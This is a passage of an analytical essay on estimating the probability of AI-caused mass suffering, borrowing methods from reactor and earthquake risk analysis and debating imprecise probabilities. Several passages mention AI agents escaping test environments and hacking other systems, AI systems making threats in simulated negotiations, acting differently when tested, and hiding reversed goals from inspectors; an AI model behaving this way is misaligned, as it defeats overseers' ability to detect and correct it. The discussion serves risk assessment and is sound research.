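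Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, object to pooling the world's reactors. A simple count treats a Soviet reactor in 1986 as equivalent to an American one today, although designs, sites and regulations differ and operators have made changes after past accidents. They consider such counts too coarse for regulation, but accept that a large gap between the counts and the models' estimates should lead analysts to re-examine their methods.

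The objection to pooling plants is sound, but no single plant has run long enough to test its own estimate. An analyst who refuses to pool any plants can therefore never be shown to be wrong, because after every accident someone can point out that the plant was unusual and that engineers have since fixed the problem. A reasonable compromise is to agree on the comparison group and the counting rules before the next accident.

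### Counting lesser AI events

An s-risk panel could make its work easier to audit by also estimating the frequency of events common enough to count within a few years. If it expected two AI incidents of a certain kind per year and regulators received 40 reports, readers would have good reason to doubt its other estimates.

New laws are starting to create such records. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Counts alone won't be enough, since incidents could become more common simply because people use more AI. Pipe analysts divide the number of cracks by weld-years. An AI panel would need a similar denominator, such as the hours AI agents work without supervision, and companies would have to disclose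 it. A new reporting law can also increase the number of reports even if the number of incidents stays the same.

Some recent incidents look like precursors to a loss of control. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Reactor analysts assign each precursor a conditional probability, the chance that it would have led to core damage. A panel could do the same for escapes. If it counted 20 escapes in a year and gave each a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a permanent loss of control, the total for that year would be about two in 10,000.

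As with the pipes, the result would depend mostly on a conditional probability that nobody has measured. The panel would also have to decide how to count failures with a shared cause, as with Fukushima. If a single software fault let copies of one system out of 50 test environments, the panel could count one escape or 50, which would change its total by a factor of 50. The result would also be the probability of losing control, which is different from the probability of an s-risk.

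### A physical limit on digital suffering

Computers need energy, which limits how many digital minds can exist. Ana and Ben, the invented experts, considered a future in which digital workers together experience 5 × 10^12 years before 2100. If each worker needs one kilowatt to run at human speed, that experience would take 5,000 terawatt-years of energy, about 250 times what the world uses in a year. Ana and Ben would have to explain where the energy comes from or give this future a lower probability.

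If each worker needs only 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the total falls to five years of the world's energy use. Nobody knows how much computation a mind needs to suffer, so this limit is much less certain than the strength of rock, but it is still useful at the top of the curve. A panel that extends its curve to 10^16 person-years should say how much energy that would take, just as the Yucca Mountain analysts should have asked whether rock could carry shaking of 11 *g*.

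An energy limit can't show that a smaller s-risk is unlikely. Even at one kilowatt per worker, 10^10 years of digital suffering would need only about half the energy the world uses in a year.

### Which routes have precursors

The routes to an s-risk differ greatly in how much warning anyone could expect:

| Route | Precursors so far | What a panel could track |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss in alignment | At least one: the 2019 training bug at OpenAI | How often developers find reversed or badly distorted goals, and how late |
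| Cruel rulers | Past atrocities, and governments' present use of AI to watch people | Whether AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse orders |
| Threats between AI systems | No known real case of one AI system threatening another with mass suffering | How often systems make and carry out threats in simulated negotiations |
| Digital labor | None that anyone could confirm | The number of AI workers, and any features that researchers link to suffering |

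The near-miss route most resembles cracks in a pipe, because developers can find and fix small versions of the mistake. Incident-reporting laws may help, although a developer that catches a reversed goal before release might not have to report it.

The historical record of cruel rulers is long, but a regime that torments its subjects won't report its own abuses, so a panel would have to rely on journalists, refugees and human rights groups. AI could also change the risk more quickly than past atrocities would suggest.

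Evidence about threats between AI systems would have to come from experiments until powerful systems bargain over important resources. A company could run thousands of simulated negotiations, but systems might behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

Digital labor is the hardest route to monitor. A database could contain no reports of suffering because no AI system suffers, or because nobody knows how to recognize it. An empty database would therefore give Ben no reason to lower his 50 percent estimate. Factory farming has a similar economic cause, but it isn't a precursor to digital suffering the way a crack is to a break.

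### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

Experts can find reasons to dismiss an event that contradicts their estimate. A panel can make this harder by writing down its indicators, and how much each should change the estimate, before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI-risk skeptics did something like this with their conditional forecasts.

Suppose a panel gives the threats route a probability of one in 10,000. It agrees to test new AI systems in 1,000 simulated negotiations each year, and its members expect the systems to threaten to harm third parties about ten times a year. They decide to triple the route's probability if there are more than 50 such threats in a year, and to halve it if there are none in three successive years. These multipliers are judgments too, but readers can see whether the panel follows them. Members who want to ignore a result would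 have to explain publicly why their earlier reasoning was wrong.

The panel also needs a date for its next estimate. In 2008 the NRC promised to re-evaluate its pipe-break frequencies periodically, using an international database of pipe failures and better simulations. The re-examination came 17 years later, in 2025. That delay may be tolerable for pipes that change slowly, but it is too long for AI, which changes faster.

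An s-risk panel could update its counts and indicators every six months and repeat the full elicitation every two years, or sooner if an agreed indicator appears. Half of the experts could return each time, and half could be new. If both groups gave similar estimates that differed from the previous ones, new evidence would be a likely explanation. If only the new experts' estimates differed, the change would more likely come from the choice of panel.

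## Where the comparison with earthquakes and reactors fails

Analysts check a hazard estimate against evidence from related events, such as a smaller pipe break, an older eruption or a rock that past earthquakes did not topple. Some critics of AI forecasting argue that nothing is related closely enough to the worst AI outcomes to serve as a check. AI also differs from faults and pipes in that it changes faster, people and machines react to forecasts about it, and less theory supports the estimates.

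### Events with no reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, known as a reference class. She can calculate the probability from a theory that both trust. Or she can offer her own judgment and point to her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for existential risk from AI, and their argument applies at least as strongly to s-risks.

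An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, but the estimate is still accurate enough to set a price. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for human extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

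Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record makes estimates of rare events more credible. In one example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. If they forecast separate sets of events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to be 95 percent likely to have the higher logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

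That claim is too strong, because the number depends on a mix of questions, few of them about rare events. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events expects three to happen. By her own figures, the chance of seeing none is about 5 percent, so a panel could detect her exaggeration with a few hundred well-chosen questions. But this would show only that she exaggerates the chances of the kinds of rare events on the test.

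Their main concern is political. They hold that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must explain any probability it acts on. They accept forecasting as an academic activity and praise the 2022 persuasion tournament for publishing its reasoning. A documented elicitation would partly meet their demand because outsiders could read the reasons, but documenting the reasons would not make them convincing.

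Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people have to make judgments about unprecedented events anyway. She compares AI risk to nuclear escalation, where the precedents are one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several close calls. Forecasters can still ask how a particular event, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the danger.

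Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. One of their readers similarly objected that nobody can be confident restrictions would increase a risk that nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor offer better support for their advice to choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks.

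### What pipe engineers have instead

The largest pipe breaks have never happened either, so the lack of past cases can't be enough to make an estimate worthless. Engineers have counts of small breaks and cracks, and they have fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow. For a crack through a wide plate, the intensity of stress at its tip is

K = σ√(πa)

where σ is the stress pulling the plate apart and *a* is half the crack's length. The crack spreads suddenly when *K* reaches the metal's toughness, which engineers measure by breaking samples in a laboratory. Doubling the crack's length raises *K* by about 41 percent. Reactor pipes need more complicated formulas because their steel stretches before it tears, but the principle is the same. An engineer who knows the size of a crack can calculate how close the pipe is to breaking.

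Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids for the same reason. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the physical relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often larger ones occur.

An s-risk panel can count some lesser events, but it has no equivalent of fracture mechanics to relate them to larger ones. If an AI system threatens a third party in a simulated negotiation, no formula gives the chance that a much more powerful system would make and carry out a threat to cause mass suffering. The lack of such a method is a more serious problem than the lack of a reference class. Counts of lesser events can still support parts of an estimate, but the panel has to guess how far they apply to systems nobody has built.

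### A process that changes within months

A fault behaves much the same from one century to the next, so a geologist can use past earthquakes to estimate the rate of future ones. But AI forecasters have had to revise even their basic inputs several times in one year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Two months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them.

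METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent.

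Estimates of earthquake hazard also change when seismologists learn more, even though the fault stays the same. With AI, the process being forecast may itself have sped up. The group wrote quickly, warned of possible modeling errors and could not say with confidence why its model had failed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other forecasters who revised their views after the METR report, along with many skeptics.

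A change of this size could have a small or large effect on an s-risk estimate. Carla, the invented expert, gave an 80 percent chance that very capable AI would arrive before 2100 and a one in 2,000 chance of an s-risk if it did, or one in 2,500 overall. If the news makes her 99 percent sure that such AI will arrive, her overall estimate rises by less than a quarter. But if she also thinks an early arrival leaves too little time for safety work, she might raise the conditional probability to one in 500, and her overall estimate would be about five times as high as before.

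A panel can handle some of this by asking experts for separate estimates for AI that arrives before 2030, during the 2030s, or after the 2030s. When the expected date moves, anyone can change the weights on those cases without interviewing the experts again. This won't help if the experts misjudged what the systems would be like.

### People and AI systems that respond to forecasts

Unlike an earthquake forecast, which doesn't affect the fault, a forecast of an AI disaster might lead people to prevent it. If a panel gives an s-risk a probability of 1 percent and governments respond with measures that cut the probability to 0.1 percent, both numbers could be right. Hickman counts the chance that governments will intervene among the reasons forecasters disagree.

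AI has no clean baseline for estimating risk without new precautions, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A world in which AI becomes far more capable and nobody improves its safety isn't a realistic baseline. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this kind of estimate works for asteroids, because astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. It also works fairly well for climate change.

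The reader thought this made the probabilities useless. A panel can avoid most of the problem by describing two specific futures, such as one in which today's laws stay in force and one in which governments also require independent tests. Lifland and colleagues similarly forecast AI progress without a deliberate slowdown, then use the result to argue for a pause. If developers do pause, slower progress won't show that the forecast was wrong.

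Opponents who adapt are harder to model. Suppose an AI system gains 10 units if another system yields to its threat, but loses 1 unit by making the threat, whatever happens. It gains on average only if the chance of yielding is above 10 percent. If that chance falls from 12 percent to 8 percent, making the threat goes from an average gain to an average loss. A small change in one system's policy could therefore end a long run of threats, or start threats where there had been none.

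Nuclear regulators face this problem with sabotage. The NRC specifies what kind of attackers a plant must be able to defeat, and doesn't base that requirement on an estimate of how often attacks will happen. An s-risk study could similarly assess whether a safeguard would withstand a described threat. That would still require some idea of which threats are plausible enough to prepare for.

### No accepted theory of which systems can suffer

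The 1998 earthquake study at Yucca Mountain predicted impossible shaking. Researchers found the mistake partly by calculating how much stress rock can bear, but nobody can make a comparable calculation to check estimates of suffering in software.

The leading theories of consciousness have different implications for whether digital minds could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious when it makes information available to many of its parts at once, which a program might do. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, and the theory's supporters conclude that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. Even if researchers settled on a theory of consciousness, they would still have to work out which conscious states are painful.

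The comparison with earthquakes and reactors is weakest at the top of the severity curve. For Ana and Ben, the probability of exceeding 10^12 person-years of severe suffering depended entirely on digital minds. Estimating it therefore requires a theory of machine consciousness, which isn't needed to estimate whether a cruel ruler with AI will torment millions of people.

A panel can report separately on whether digital workers can suffer, but averaging the experts' answers won't supply the theory needed to settle the question.

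### A range instead of a single probability

Some philosophers argue that a person with so little evidence shouldn't hold a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the alternative of representing belief with a set of probabilities. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, gives the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this answer silly, because nobody's evidence about the weather supports eight digits. If evidence limits precision in this way, the remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be.

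DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that precise probabilities can be arbitrary. For example, pausing AI development could reduce existential risk by giving safety researchers time to catch up, but it could also increase the risk by leaving the lead to less careful developers who ignore the pause. Someone might study all the arguments and still find no reason to weigh them one way rather than another. DiGiovanni thinks such a person may suspend judgment, and that giving a precise number would hide the lack of a reason for it.

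A range of probabilities differs from a confidence interval around a best guess. A person whose probability is exactly 50 percent should come to favor a pause after learning any small fact that supports one. A person with a wide range could reasonably remain undecided even if an open letter calling for a pause, which has nearly 34,000 signatures, gained another 6,000.

DiGiovanni starts from the maximality rule for making decisions with a range of probabilities. Under this rule, a person prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected value for every probability in the range. If the rule eliminates neither of two options, the person can choose between them for other reasons, such as a duty not to deceive anyone.

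### Decisions under a range from 10^-8 to 10^-3

Suppose a panel agrees only that the probability of AI causing more than 10^12 person-years of severe suffering before 2100 is between 10^-8 and 10^-3. The upper bound is 100,000 times the lower, but people can still use the range to make some decisions.

Let *r* be the fraction by which a precaution cuts the probability. Let *C* be its cost, measured as the person-years of severe suffering that the same resources could reliably prevent elsewhere. If the disaster involves 10^12 person-years, the precaution is worth its cost when the probability is higher than

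p* = C / (r × 10^12)

The costs and effects below are invented:

| Precaution | *C* (person-years) | *r* | Break-even probability *p** | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check new AI systems for reversed goals | 100 | 10% | 10^-9 | Do it, since even 10^-8 is higher |
| Fund a large research program on threats between AI systems | 100,000 | 10% | 10^-6 | Open |
| Halt AI worldwide and give up the medical advances it would bring | 10^10 | 90% | 1.1 × 10^-2 | Don't do it for this reason alone, since even 10^-3 is lower |

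The panel can stop arguing about the first and third decisions, though other risks might still justify a halt. For the second, it only needs to find out whether the probability is above or below one in a million. That is easier than agreeing on a number, and the panel then knows which evidence to look for.

Someone who insists on a single probability could average the six powers of ten from 10^-8 to 10^-3, giving each equal weight. The mean would be about 1.9 × 10^-4, nearly 200 times the break-even point for the research program. But 90 percent of that mean comes from the highest figure, 10^-3, and the panel had no particular reason to weight the six figures equally.

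The example also assumes that *r* is known and positive. If the check might lower the risk by 10 percent or raise it by 1 percent, the first decision is also uncertain, and narrowing the range for the disaster won't resolve it.

### Objections to ranges

Each end of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. If the panel had chosen 10^-10 as its lower end, the check for reversed goals would no longer have been clearly worthwhile. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends are vague, but he thinks a range is still less arbitrary than one number.

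The panel can't avoid making judgments by using the widest possible range of probabilities. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that a belief spread over everything from 0 to 1 can prevent learning. The set then includes views that no amount of ordinary evidence would change, so the range stays as wide as before. To learn from evidence, the panel has to exclude some probabilities.

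Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, objects that ranges can lead people to refuse a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 10 to 80 percent may refuse each bet, since either could have a negative expected value. A defender of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider both bets together. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies similarly to "money pump" arguments, in which a series of trades leaves someone worse off. He says these arguments assume that people must judge each choice without regard to earlier ones.

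Other critics accept ranges but reject the maximality rule because it so rarely gives an answer. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the rule conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed. For example, it may not favor a charity that distributes malaria nets over one that grants sick children's wishes, because the nets could affect population growth and the distant future in ways nobody can weigh.

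Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) describes a hypothetical group of beings who face lifelong torture. The expected effect of an action ranges from preventing all the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. The maximality rule permits doing nothing, because one extreme probability can block a choice that nearly all the others support. Vinding proposes degrees of justification instead. One simple version divides the sum of the lowest and highest expected values by the difference between them, which gives a score from −1 to 1 when the range includes zero.

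For the invented research program, the net benefit runs from −99,000 to 99,900,000 person-years, so the score is 0.998. The score seems to settle the question because the upper end is about a thousand times farther from zero than the lower end. Someone who finds 10^-3 far too high would reject the score for the same reason they rejected the mean.

Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument that we can't tell which actions do the most good overall. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even people who give ranges of probabilities can rule out some options (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Suppose option X is worth 10 under one theory and 0 under another, Y is worth 0 and 10, and Z is worth 4 under both. Neither X nor Y beats Z under both theories, but tossing a coin to choose between X and Y is worth 5 on average under each, so nobody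 should choose Z.

The judges said that none of the 76 essays had significantly changed their minds. That is weak evidence for DiGiovanni's position, since he was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had helped develop the argument.

Supporters of single probabilities also point out that skilled forecasters beat chance on hard political questions by giving precise answers. DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't show how precise anyone should be about the far future, where an error in the third decimal place can be larger than the probability itself. That objection is hard to dismiss for one-in-a-million events.

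### Upper bounds and rankings

A panel that can't agree on an estimate of a route's probability might still agree on a maximum, because a route can't be more likely than any step it requires. If experts agree that powerful AI systems have at most a 10 percent chance of bargaining over the same resources before 2100, a route that requires such bargaining is at most 10 percent likely, however badly the experts misjudge the other steps.

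This maximum is reliable but too high to settle any of the three invented decisions. To rule out the research program, the panel would need a maximum below one in a million for the risk the program addresses. A maximum for s-risks as a whole would also have to cover routes nobody has thought of, and it couldn't be lower than the risk that remains if the panel's argument is flawed.

Ranking the routes needs even less agreement. If a panel's probabilities are all 1,000 times too high, the ranking is still correct. A foundation with a fixed budget could use the ranking to decide what to fund first, but a government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend.

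The most probable route isn't always the best one to work on. Suppose digital labor has a probability of 10^-3 and threats between AI systems have a probability of 10^-4, and the same money would cut the first by 1 percent or the second by 20 percent. Working on digital labor would lower the total risk by 10^-5, and working on threats by 2 × 10^-5. If experts rank the routes in opposite orders, as the invented experts Fiona and Gus did, the panel should report that it has no agreed ranking.

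### Estimating what an intervention changes

People who disagree about how likely a risk is can still agree on the proportion by which a precaution would reduce it. One expert might think independent testing would lower the probability of an s-risk from 10^-3 to 8 × 10^-4, and another might think from 10^-7 to 8 × 10^-8. Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 10,000, but both expect testing to cut it by 20 percent.

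Researchers can test parts of such a claim. A company could reverse the goals of 100 small models and see how many an inspection team finds. If the team found 90, the panel would have evidence about how well the inspection works, although a more capable system might hide its goals better.

For larger interventions, even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. DiGiovanni argues that people who try to improve the far future have repeatedly found reasons to think an apparently good action was bad, and should expect to find more. His argument is most persuasive for policies that affect the whole world for decades, and less so for a test that stops one company from releasing a model with reversed goals, because the test's causal chain is short and people can observe most of it. A panel could therefore start with narrow precautions and estimate the chance that each makes things worse.

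### Whether a rough number helps or misleads

Hickman argues that words such as "negligible" hide disagreements because people interpret them differently. Numbers also let people follow how a forecast changes. In late 2021 and early 2022, journalists and officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34 percent on December 15, 45 percent on January 28 and 70 percent on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24.

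Numbers can also expose mistakes, including one in Hickman's example. She imagines a skeptic who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of one in a million and a severe AI-assisted cyberattack a probability of 1 percent. If the attack happened, the skeptic would raise the probability of catastrophe to one in 1,000. But 1 percent of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, so the skeptic's original estimate for catastrophe should have been at least ten times higher. Nobody could have found this contradiction if the skeptic had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worrying."

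Narayanan and Kapoor worry that these probabilities are falsely precise. In their account, experts put numbers on vague fears, policymakers translate those numbers back into vague fears, and in the process people come to trust a guess as they would a measurement. A government that treats a 1 percent chance of billions of deaths as a measured quantity could use it to justify almost any restriction.

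The Ukraine forecasts don't answer this objection, because the event was only weeks away and the public soon knew the outcome. The contradiction in Hickman's example is a better answer because it could be found without any outcome to check against, though numbers that are consistent can still all be far too high.

Rough probabilities help experts on a panel find contradictions and work out which disagreements matter, but a single published figure is likely to be repeated without its explanation, as the AI survey medians often have been. The panel could instead announce that its members agree the probability is above one in a billion, disagree about whether it is above one in a million, and support the check for reversed goals either way. A newspaper could still report that experts see "up to a one in 1,000 chance" of mass suffering.
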